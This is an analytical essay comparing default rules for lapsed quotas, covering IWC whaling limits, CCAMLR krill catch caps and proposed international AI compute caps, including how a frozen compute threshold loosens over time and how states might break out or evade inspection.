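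IWC members have never agreed on commercial catch limits above zero. The commission's scientists had a method for calculating safe catches by 1994, but talks on the accompanying inspections reached an impasse in 2007, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Members that want no commercial whaling had little reason to finish those talks, since the zero limit applied in the meantime and they needed only a little over a quarter of the votes to keep it. The latest attempt to reopen commercial whaling failed in 2026, when a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda was withdrawn on the last day of the meeting (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

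The zero catch limit has therefore lasted through four decades of disagreement, although Norway and Iceland hunt under formal objections, which the convention allows, and Japan left the IWC in 2019. Even so, the IWC's table of *Total catches since 1986* adds up to about 56,800 whales by 2018, including subsistence and scientific hunts. In the 1960s, whalers killed more than that in a single year. Whales had become scarce long before 1986, so the moratorium explains only part of the decline in catches.

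Paragraph 13 exempts subsistence hunts by indigenous and local communities in Alaska, the Russian region of Chukotka, Greenland, and St. Vincent and the Grenadines, and sets a catch limit for each hunt for specified years. The Schedule's zero catch limit applies only to commercial whaling, so a government could argue that when those years end, the subsistence hunt may continue without a limit. Members have generally taken the opposite view, that a hunt without a current limit may not take any whales.

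### One vote short in 2002

The limits for bowhead whales, which Alaska and Chukotka share, allowed hunters to land 280 whales from 1998 to 2002. In May 2002, at a meeting in Shimonoseki, Japan, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted on a renewal. Its scientists had found that the stock could sustain the hunt, and the members acknowledged that the communities needed it. The IWC's *Press Release from 54th Annual Meeting* (2002) reported 32 votes in favor, 11 against, and 2 abstentions. The renewal needed three quarters of the 43 votes cast for or against, which meant 33, so it failed by one vote. Nunatsiaq News' *Commission bans bowhead whaling in Russia and Alaska* reported that the IWC had never before refused to renew a subsistence quota.

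Some opponents said Japan should also receive whales for four of its coastal whaling villages, but stressed that Alaska and Chukotka deserved their limits too. Members had rejected Japan's request for 50 minke whales by 21 votes to 20. A Japanese delegate argued that the villagers' livelihoods were much like those of subsistence hunters. The American delegation replied that Japan wanted meat for supermarkets, while the Alaskans wanted it for family dinner tables (The Japan Times' *IWC meeting ends in a bitter divide* (2002)).

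The zero default made this linkage worth trying. If the deadlock continued, Alaska and Chukotka would lose their whole hunt, at no loss to the countries blocking it. With a rollover, the same 11 votes would have left the old limits in place and given Japan no leverage. In Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, a harsh fallback helps the officials who write the proposal, but at the IWC it helped a minority that could only vote no, because others would suffer the consequences.

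Japan still gained little from opposing the bowhead quota. At a special meeting in Cambridge, England, on 14 October, the members approved the bowhead limits by consensus, again allowing 280 whales over five years and at most 67 struck in any one year (International Whaling Commission (2002)). The same meeting rejected a Japanese resolution on coastal whaling by 19 votes to 16. The quota's opponents had said in May that the hunters deserved it, which presumably made it awkward to hold out until the hunt closed.

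The old limits ran to the end of 2002, so the zero limit never took effect. But whaling communities spent months thinking they might have to break the law to hunt, according to Alaska Public Media's *Reactions from Utqiagvik on a whaling quota rule change* (2018). The solution also depended on timing, because the May vote left seven months to find one.

### Greenland hunts without a quota

Ten years later, in Panama City, the United States, Russia and St. Vincent and the Grenadines asked to renew their limits at the old levels. The proposal passed by 48 votes to 10. Denmark, which represents Greenland at the International Whaling Commission (IWC), asked for one more humpback and nine more fin whales a year. According to the IWC's *Press Release* from the meeting, the commission's scientists considered all the proposed hunts acceptable for conservation.

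Several members doubted that Greenland needed more whales, because restaurants there served whale meat to tourists and supermarkets sold it. The UK government's *UK Commissioner's Report* (2012) describes how other EU countries pressed Denmark to revise the request, knowing that an increase would not win consensus. Denmark insisted on a vote and lost by 34 to 25, with 3 abstentions. It did not then ask for the old quota, so Greenland had no quota from January 2013.

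Greenland's hunters carried on. The IWC's own table shows what they caught off both coasts.

| Year | Fin | Humpback | Minke | Bowhead | Total | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5 | 8 | 189 | 1 | 203 | Yes |
| 2012 | 5 | 10 | 152 | 0 | 167 | Yes |
| 2013 | 9 | 8 | 181 | 0 | 198 | None |
| 2014 | 12 | 7 | 157 | 0 | 176 | None |
| 2015 | 12 | 6 | 139 | 1 | 158 | Yes |

The catch averaged 187 whales a year in the two years without a quota, the same as in the five years before, so the zero default had no visible effect on the total. Members carry out IWC decisions through their own national laws, so only the authorities that had just asked to catch more whales could have enforced the zero.

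Greenland still kept informally to the limits the members had refused, which suited it better than the expired ones. It told NAMMCO (2017), a regional body for marine mammals in the North Atlantic, that it was following the IWC scientists' advice of 10 humpbacks and had caught 8. In 2014 it caught 12 fin whales, above the expired limit of 10 but well below the 19 it had requested.

In September 2014 the members approved a new quota for 2015 to 2018, this time with the EU's support. Terra Daily reported that observers had expected this because the EU and the United States wanted to bring Greenland back under the IWC's control. The new quota gave Greenland 19 fin whales and 10 humpbacks a year, the increase it had failed to win in 2012, but cut its limit for minke whales off the west coast from 178 to 164.

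Without a deal, Greenland's legal quota was zero, but in practice it could take about 190 whales a year and face some criticism, so it was not desperate for a deal. The members who had voted no were the ones who needed to recover something, the IWC's authority over the hunt. A zero default puts pressure on a party only if someone can enforce it, or if the party cares enough about the law to stop by itself. The Alaskans seem to have cared a good deal about the law, so the same default threatened them far more.

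### Automatic renewal, with conditions

To avoid a repeat of 2002, the US government and the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, which represents the bowhead hunters, proposed at the IWC's 2018 meeting in Brazil that limits renew automatically. The members adopted a revised version by 58 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* contains the rule. Starting in 2026, the limits for each stock continue for another six years if all of these conditions hold:

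- The scientists have developed a strike limit algorithm for the hunt, a tested formula that calculates how many whales hunters may safely strike.
- The Scientific Committee advises, in 2024 and every six years after that, that the limits will not harm the stock.
- No country that relies on the stock has asked to change its limits on grounds of need.
- The Commission finds that the hunting country has submitted its information on time, and that this information describes a continuation of the hunt as it was.

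Under the last condition, members still have a decision to make, but the rule probably lowers the number of votes a hunting country needs. A new limit takes three quarters of the votes because it amends the Schedule. The IWC makes its other decisions by simple majority, according to the Council of the European Union. A finding that a country has met the conditions does not amend the Schedule, so it would probably need only a simple majority. If so, the 32 votes of 2002 would have been more than enough.

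The rule would have helped Greenland only partly in 2012. By asking for more fin and humpback whales, Greenland would have given up automatic renewal for those two stocks, and its limits for them could still have fallen to zero. Its minke limits would have continued because the conditions apply stock by stock, and minkes made up about 90% of its catch. The third condition therefore makes it risky to ask for more, both for the hunters who ask and for their neighbors. If Chukotka's hunters asked for more bowheads, for example, Alaska's limits would also need a new vote.

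In 2018 the drafters also set the limits for seven years, to the end of 2025, instead of six as in the previous block. The first decision on renewal was due in September 2024, fifteen months before the limits expired, and later decisions will keep the same lead. This gives the members time to hold a special meeting, like the one in Cambridge, if a renewal fails.

Conservation groups objected that the safeguards were thin. A WWF representative quoted by Digital Journal complained that members had approved the renewal "without establishing how any concerns or questions will be addressed". The rule provides no lower limit to fall back on if scientists advise that the current one has become harmful. Members would have to agree on a new number by a three-quarters majority, and if they failed, the hunt would again have no quota. A clause that reduced the limit by a set fraction, like India's 90%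 guarantee to Bangladesh on the Ganges, would have avoided this sudden drop.

### The first renewal

The procedure passed its first test in Lima, Peru, in September 2024. The Scientific Committee advised that none of the current limits would harm the stocks. The most delicate question seems to have been about eastern North Pacific gray whales, which had died in unusually high numbers. The subcommittee on subsistence whaling discussed how the deaths affected the formula for that stock and concluded that the unusual mortality had ended. It also found that every hunting country had met the timeline and was continuing its hunt as before.

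The members then extended all the limits for six years by consensus. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the decision as free of "rancor or debate". Nick Gales of Australia, who chaired the meeting, recalled how hard the 2018 negotiations had been and said the outcome showed that trust now existed. Limits that had caused conflict in 2002 and 2012 therefore carried over into 2026 unchanged.

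Since nobody opposed the renewal, the episode doesn't show how the conditions would work in a dispute. Japan, whose grievance had driven the conflict in 2002, was no longer a member. Antigua and Barbuda did bring a resolution aimed at lifting the moratorium to the same meeting. But under the new rule, its supporters had much less to gain from holding up the subsistence limits as leverage, and they did not do so when the resolution failed to win consensus.

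This procedure requires a check of the old numbers every six years before they continue, unlike the IMF's unconditional rollover. It suits cases where hunters mostly want the same number of whales as before and a scientific body can judge whether that number is still safe. It is much less useful to a party that wants a larger share.

### A krill limit waiting for its shares

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, and fleets catch them for fish feed and dietary supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages the fishery. It has 27 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a measure or its renewal.

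Nearly all krill fishing takes place in the Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean, where the scientifically based limit is 5.61 million tonnes a season. Fleets may take only 620,000 tonnes, about 11% of that, until CCAMLR's members divide the full amount among smaller areas. The commission's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) traces the 620,000-tonne figure to 1991, when members added up the largest catch ever taken in each part of the sector. At first, exceeding it would only have obliged the members to set limits for separate areas. In 2007 they made it a ceiling on the catch. They have never agreed on how to divide the full amount, so the ceiling still applies.

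This unusual and rather clever default leaves most of the full limit uncaught until the members agree on how to divide it. It resembles a zero default but allows enough catch for the industry to survive. For years it did not constrain the fleets, because they caught far less than the 620,000 tonnes it allowed.

In 2009 the members added a second rule, which capped the catch in each of four areas at a share of the interim amount so that vessels could not take all of it in one place. The shares added up to 130%, which left the fleets some choice about where to fish. The shares were assigned to areas, and no country had its own quota.

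| Area | Cap under the old rule (tonnes) | Catch in 2023/24 | Catch in 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 (25%) | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 (45%) | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 (45%) | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 (15%) | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The two rules had different defaults. The overall limit had no end date and would continue until the members agreed on something else. The area rule expired unless they renewed it, and by 2024 they had extended it three times, for a year each time. The members decide by consensus, and in October 2024 they failed to agree on a fourth extension while negotiating a wider plan that would also have created a marine reserve, according to The Maritime Executive's *Antarctic krill fishery hits cap prompting overfishing concerns* (2025).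 The area rule ended with the season on 30 November 2024, and the overall limit remained in force.

### Where the vessels went

In 2024/25 the fleets shifted their fishing to the Antarctic Peninsula. The season before, they had stopped fishing there in May, after reaching the area's cap, and gone on to South Georgia. This time they passed the old cap in May and stayed, taking another 98,000 tonnes in July alone. By the season's end they had caught more than twice as much off the peninsula as the old rule allowed, and South Georgia's share of the catch had fallen from almost a third to less than 1%. The Maritime Executive notes that the vessels concentrated on small, productive spots that whales and seals also prefer.

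The catch reached the 620,000-tonne limit at the end of July, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early. It had never closed early before. The final catch was 624,918 tonnes, 0.8% over the limit. The overall limit held well partly because it was easy to monitor. Only 12 vessels were fishing, and they had to report their catch every five days.

The lapse of the area rule probably brought the closure forward, but it may not have been the only cause, since catches had been rising for years. Under the old caps, the fleets could have taken at most 434,000 tonnes from the peninsula and the South Orkneys together. To reach 620,000 tonnes, they would have needed another 186,000 from South Georgia, which is more than they had caught there in any season since 2000, so they might have reached the total, but probably not by August.

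It is harder to determine how much the crowding harmed whales and penguins than where the catch came from. The whole interim limit is less than 1% of the krill estimated in a 2019 survey (The Fish Site, 2026). But area limits are meant to protect animals that feed near the fishing grounds and cannot use krill hundreds of kilometers away. A safe total does little to protect them if the fleets take most of it from their feeding area.

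### Two more meetings without a division

At the October 2025 meeting, the members discussed but could not agree on a staged package of new catch limits, more monitoring and parts of a proposed reserve around the peninsula. The following season again had only the overall limit, and the fleets reached it on 12 August 2026, according to ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026).

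The 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, ended on 30 October, again without revised krill rules or new reserves (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The season that opened on 1 December 2026 is therefore the third in a row without area limits. *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026) was more optimistic and described momentum for an agreement in 2027.

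There is some reason for that hope. The interim limit now closes the fishery for more than three months a year, which gives the fishing countries a motive to agree on a division. They had no such motive when catches were small. But since the area limits lapsed, they can catch as much of the total as they like on the best grounds, and a new agreement would take away some of that freedom. Members that want stronger protection may not want to release more of the 5.61 million tonnes in exchange for restoring area limits that existed until 2024. The default puts some pressure on both camps, but so far not enough to produce an agreement.

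### The race for an undivided cap

A total without national shares also gives countries a reason to buy more boats than they need. Suppose A and B in the fisheries example keep their cap of 10,000 tonnes but lose the division into 7,000 and 3,000. A's fleet can land 1,500 tonnes a week and B's can land 500, so they reach the cap in five weeks, with 7,500 tonnes for A and 2,500 for B. If B doubles its fleet, the season lasts four weeks, and B's catch rises to 4,000 tonnes while A's falls to 6,000. A then has a reason to buy more boats as well. The stock is as safe as before, but both countries pay for vessels that sit idle most of the year.

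Letting only the shares lapse also weakens the pressure to renegotiate. A does slightly better in the race than under the old division, so it has little reason to resume talks quickly until B starts building. The standing cap removes the danger to the stock, which might otherwise have pushed both toward a deal.

The krill figures show some signs of such a race. By the end of July 2025, the 12 vessels had caught about 622,000 tonnes, compared with about 427,000 for the same number of vessels a year earlier. They caught 24,000 tonnes in the first month, up from 7,000 the previous season. Norway took 52% of the season's catch, China took 37%, and Chile, South Korea and Ukraine took the remaining 11%.

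Convenience could explain much of the increase, however, because the vessels no longer had to leave the peninsula when the fishing was good. Krill had no national shares before 2024 either, but in 2025 the fleets reached the total limit for the first time, so each country's catch reduced what the others could take. If a race had taken hold, the fishery should have closed earlier in 2026, once every company knew that the limit would restrict catches. It closed 11 days later than in 2025, with about 11 vessels taking part. China had notified CCAMLR that it might send six vessels for that season and Norway four, so both could still speed up their fishing.

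## AI compute caps: what proposals say about expiry and how a frozen cap ages

A fixed cap on the computing power, or compute, used to train AI models would loosen over time. Researchers keep finding methods that get the same result from less compute, so a cap that nobody updates allows more capable models every year. The interim krill limit, which dates from 1991, has not loosened in this way, because a tonne of krill still feeds as many penguins as it did then. The drafts published so far mostly keep the old number in place when governments disagree, or have no rule for that case.

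### What a compute cap could limit

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialized chips, which perform a vast number of arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). The same chips can then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. A cap could apply at several points in this process.

| What the cap limits | Example | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
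| Chips made | A ceiling on the annual production of AI chips | Using chips that already exist |
| Chips held | A ceiling on each country's stock | Hiding chips, or buying faster ones if the cap counts units |
| Cluster size | At most 16 top-end chips linked together outside monitored sites | Training across many small clusters |
| Computation per training run | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Better training methods, or more computation at inference |
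| Share of compute spent on making AI more capable | 15% of a company's compute | Increasing the company's total compute |

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines several of these. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers AI far smarter than humans a threat to human survival. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. The governing council could also limit chip production so that no country builds up the capacity for a fast breakout.

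Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer to limit the share of compute that AI companies use for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. But once that company's total compute reached 4.3 times its original level, 15% of it would be as much compute as the original 64%.

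Only limits on chips made or held divide naturally into national shares. A limit on the size of each training run is the same for everyone and doesn't restrict the number of runs, so the United States and China could each carry out a thousand runs just below it. None of the three drafts compared below allocates shares to states, so governments would have to add them to turn a compute cap into a quota regime.

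No government appears to have formally proposed a compute cap by December 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask for a particular limit. In September, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable.

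### Clauses on duration and deadlock

Two other drafts deal with some of the same questions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short treaty modeled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which models above a compute threshold need safety audits. It lists provisions but has no treaty articles, which explains some of the gaps.

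| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Audits above a threshold still to be set; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Duration | Silent | Silent | Unlimited |
| Revision | Yearly review conference; a future agency adjusts the threshold | National AI safety institutes revise the threshold | A technical body proposes changes; review conference every three years |
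| Voting | Silent | Silent | Consensus of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Silent | 12 months' notice, with chips removed or destroyed |
| Deadlock | Silent | Silent | Proposed changes fail; emergency changes end after 30 days |

Miotti's draft sets no end date, so its compute threshold would stay in force even without a renewal clause. Miotti recognizes that the threshold will need to come down as methods improve, and the parties would meet at least once a year to review it. But the draft has no voting rule, so they could meet every year without changing the threshold.

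The conditional treaty leaves the threshold to a network of AI safety institutes, with no rule for resolving disagreements among them. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only five organizations that together did similar work, so it was unclear who would decide for China. The threshold determines which models need an audit, so if it were frozen, dangerous models could increasingly fall below it and escape auditing.

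Scher and colleagues address deadlock most fully. Under their proposal, if the Executive Council cannot reach consensus, the old thresholds continue for as long as the agreement lasts. This works like the IMF's rollover, except that two parties hold a veto instead of one. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds.

Under the draft's emergency procedure, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves it. If someone found a training method that made a dangerous model ten times cheaper, the Director-General could lower the limit the same day, but the United States or China could restore the old limit a month later by withholding approval. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31.

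Medium-sized runs have a harsher default. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. During a dispute, each government could halt most such training in the other's country, which amounts to a default of zero, though fear of retaliation might restrain them both.

A similar rule covers the chips. If the technical body finds that it cannot verify what the chips at a site are doing, the operator must switch them off. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so a government that wanted to keep its chips running could presumably veto the finding.

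The Council must also agree on a budget, and on a Director-General at the end of each four-year term. Scher and colleagues include no rule for continuing the previous budget or appointing an acting head. The thresholds would stay in force during a long deadlock, but the organization that checks them might run out of money.

Governments could instead agree on a pause of fixed length and ask a new organization to use that time to work out when development could safely resume. They would then need a default in case the pause ends before the organization decides.

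### How fast a frozen number loosens

Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every h months. After m months, a training run of fixed size achieves what would have taken a larger run at the start:

effective compute = actual compute × 2^(m/h)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months (h = 8), it halves 4.5 times during a three-year deadlock, falling by a factor of about 23. A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would then produce a model that would have required about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when governments set the limit. To keep capability constant, they would have to lower the limit by about 65% a year.

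The eight-month figure is a 2024 estimate based on earlier language models. Scher and colleagues use the equivalent annual rate, at which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at their limit can now achieve what took about three times as much compute in November 2025. They set the limit slightly below the compute used for models such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a run at the limit could probably now match or beat that model.

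Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump could easily happen between review conferences held every three years. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. At the 2024 rate, a threshold loosens by about 19% in that time.

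More recent evidence suggests progress has sped up, but it does not give a new value for h. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight-line or accelerating trends better predicted data held back from the analysis. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of their extra computation happens at inference, which a limit on training does not cover.

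AI systems may also be speeding up the research that makes a compute cap outdated. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in July that AI company staff and other users put their productivity gains at about twofold or fourfold, depending on the survey. METR advised caution because these estimates are self-reported. Success on textbook problems doesn't show that an AI agent can improve highly optimized training methods at a leading company.

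The factor by which a fixed cap loosens is very sensitive to h:

| Halving time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 months (2024 estimate) | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 | 512 |

A cap might also slow its own ageing, because researchers test new methods by training models and the largest tests would be illegal. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. If that ban worked perfectly, h would be infinite and the cap could stay the same.

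That seems too much to expect. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and embedded auditors. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, which may be manageable, but they estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They also accept that some progress may be impossible to stop, and that a new way of prompting an old model could greatly improve it without any training. The three-year factor would therefore probably be lower than 23 under a well-enforced ban, but it might be far higher than 23 if governments capped only compute and let AI-assisted research continue.

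The limit on unmonitored clusters also weakens with age. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secret training at that scale impractical. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after three years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about a month. To preserve the original protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about six after one year and two after two years. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to find, and if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such a model.

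### Breakout with chips already in use

Under a cap on training, most AI chips would still be running legally, because companies could keep serving existing models to customers. A government that wanted to exceed the cap would only need to switch those chips to training. The times below are extrapolated from the estimate for 16 H100s and assume that larger clusters are equally efficient, so real runs would take somewhat longer.

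| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A single large data center could therefore exceed the limit in an afternoon, faster than the United States or Russia could load warheads onto its submarines after New START ended. The figures leave out the time needed to prepare, since the government would also need training data, working code and people experienced in training large models, who might be scarce after a long research ban.

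Inspectors could slow a switch from inference to training by restricting the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so chips on slow connections can serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. A government would then have to rewire the data center before it could break out. Inspectors at the site would see the rewiring, but satellite images probably would not show it.

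A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research is even easier to reverse. After the shift in Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses 51% of its compute to serve customers, up from 19%, and leaves another 7% idle. It still owns all the chips and could return them to research by changing the software they run. Customers would notice worse service, which might be the first public sign of the reversal.

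To prevent breakout, Scher and colleagues would require a departing state, during its 12 months' notice, to destroy its covered chips and chip-making equipment or send them abroad to places the Council approves. A government that complied would need years to rebuild. But one that leaves to train larger models has little reason to give up its chips first, so the draft also allows the remaining parties to use sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against it. Miotti's treaty requires only six months' notice and a statement of reasons, and lets the departing state keep its chips.

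Scher and colleagues discuss stronger safeguards that they leave out of their proposed text, including two that would be built into the chips. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Or manufacturers could make chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. A country that left the agreement would then lose the use of its chips once the others stopped approving them. The second design builds a default of zero into the hardware, so enforcing it doesn't require inspectors. But it also gives every approving government the power to shut down part of another country's economy, which might be harder to accept than the cap.

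Scher and colleagues reject destroying the chips because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Destruction would be the surest protection, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild both its chips and the industry that makes them. But they think close monitoring can make up for a shorter breakout time, so inspectors matter more to their cap than to an arms limit that requires states to scrap weapons.

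### What inspectors would lose

Satellites can spot the largest data centers by their size and power supply. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. Finding a site does not reveal what its chips are computing, since a data center used to answer customers' questions may look the same from above as one used to train a forbidden model.

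Their inspectors would tell the difference by checking cameras, network measurements and operators' records, and by rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Governments would update a register of their large clusters every 90 days and announce planned chip transfers at least 14 days ahead. If this mandate ended with the limit, the site visits, register and notices would stop, and so would the parties' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance.

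A gap in monitoring would be hard to repair. The draft allows 120 days for the first inventory, and a second might take as long, because inspectors could no longer assume that the chips were where they had left them. They might never find out what the chips had been used for in the meantime. Oil producers who restored their quotas in 2020 could close the extra wells, but the owner of a trained model can copy the file and hide it. Even a lapse of a few weeks could therefore have a permanent effect if a party with 100,000 chips had prepared for it.

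Verification would need three things to continue through a deadlock: a legal mandate that does not expire with the limits, funding that does not depend on a new budget agreement, and site access that the inspected government cannot refuse. Scher and colleagues provide the mandate by giving their whole draft agreement unlimited duration. The draft is weak on access in a dispute, because challenge inspections of suspected sites need the Council's consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, though routine monitoring of declared sites would continue.

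Mechanisms built into the chips might eventually do some of this checking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough for use between rival states, and they knew of little progress by late 2025. Until such mechanisms are ready, they think inspectors would need constant physical access, or operators would have to switch the chips off.

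*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others comply. Governments would face the same question at every renewal, when each has to decide whether the others have complied.

But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that while monitoring can show that a party broke a rule, it doesn't give either side a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman is objecting to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The objection applies especially to a frozen cap, because the bargain changes even if everyone complies. If a country relied on its lead in chips, that lead would matter less as methods improved, and the country might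 want to leave the agreement even if its rivals were complying fully.

Company audits could preserve some information about compute use if an international mandate ended. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. This requires no treaty, so the audits could continue after one lapsed if the companies or their governments still wanted them. They would work only for compute that the auditors knew about. Lifland notes that the basic way to evade almost any compute limit is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring.

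## A stalled compute cap under each default

No government has yet faced a failed review of a compute cap, so any comparison of defaults has to use a hypothetical case. In the closest published work, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a compute limit that ends after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by the deadline, they may agree to extend the limit by two years or terminate it. Because the extension also requires agreement, the limit would presumably lapse if the parties agreed on nothing.

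No published draft AI agreement seems to include a snapback clause, which would automatically restore a limit if talks failed or a party cheated. The emergency rule in Scher and colleagues' draft instead lets a tighter limit expire after thirty days, which restores the looser one.

### The case

Suppose a treaty caps the computation its members may use to train AI models at 100 units a year. State X may use 50 units, state Y 35, and the other members 15 between them. Y now wants 45 because it has built many chips since the treaty began. X and the smaller members refuse to give up any of their shares. Every change needs unanimity, and the review fails for three years.

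Most of the chips serve customers. If their owners switched them all to training, X could do 500 units a year, Y 450 and the smaller members 50. If Y alone broke out, it could do nine times as much training as X's legal 50 units. Inspectors work under the same treaty as the cap. The compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, so after three years one unit achieves what took 22.6 units at the start.

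The members, shares and chip figures are hypothetical. No published study appears to have compared the defaults in this way, so the results rest only on these assumptions.

| Default | Legal limit | Inspectors | Effective compute after three years (100 at the start) | Y's training in a breakout | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | None | Mandate ends | Up to about 283,000 | No limit to break | Y |
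| Zero default | 0 | Stay | 0 if all obey | 450 units against none | X, if its models lead |
| Rollover | 100 | Stay | 2,260 | 9 times X's | X and the smaller members |
| Provisional application | None until a text exists | None until a text exists | As under lapse until then | As under lapse until then | Y, until then |
| Informal adherence | None, but a promise to keep to 100 | Leave unless invited | 2,260 if all keep the promise | 9 times X's, and harder to detect | Whichever state is harder to watch |

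### Lapse and the zero default

The lapse figure assumes that total training compute grows fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives that rate for the most compute-intensive models, so it is only a rough guide to national totals. At that rate, the members would use 12,500 units in three years' time, and better methods would multiply the effect of that compute by 22.6. Even without buying more chips, the members could go from 100 to 1,000 units in the first year. Y's share of the total would rise from 35% to 45%, X's would stay at 50%, and the smaller members' combined share would fall from 15% to 5%. Y can therefore hold out for longer than the smaller members can.

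The damage could begin before the deadline, since, as Finke points out, companies confident that the cap will expire could spend its last months preparing to expand. The cap may also have let chips pile up while it restrained training. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a failed pause can leave more compute in the world and so make AI capability rise faster and more dangerously later. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

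Oil producers restored their quotas in 2020 because all of them were losing money. AI companies in X and Y, by contrast, would at first welcome the end of the cap, so a lapse might last until an accident or a sudden advance by one side frightened both governments.

A zero default would put far more pressure on the talks. Companies could keep serving customers with existing models, but nobody could lawfully train a new one, even to fix a safety problem, unless the treaty made exceptions. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions to their own limit for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

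This pressure wouldn't necessarily produce a fair deal. The smaller members would lose 15 units and X would lose 50, so the smaller members could withhold consent until X gave them something in return, much as Japan's supporters tried to do with the bowhead hunt in 2002. X might also be in no hurry if its models were ahead, because a ban on training would stop Y from catching up. Any member that cheated would have the world's only new models. Governments would probably end the deadlock quickly, either by agreeing to an interim deal or, if they no longer trusted each other, by openly defying the ban.

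### Rollover and informal adherence

Under rollover, the members know what the law requires and inspectors can check compliance. X can keep its 50 units by refusing every proposal. But after three years the cap has loosened too much to serve its purpose. An outdated IMF quota mostly hurts the countries that want larger shares, whereas an outdated compute cap also hurts X if X joined because it feared what more capable models might do. That fear, or a threat by Y to withdraw, could bring X back to the talks.

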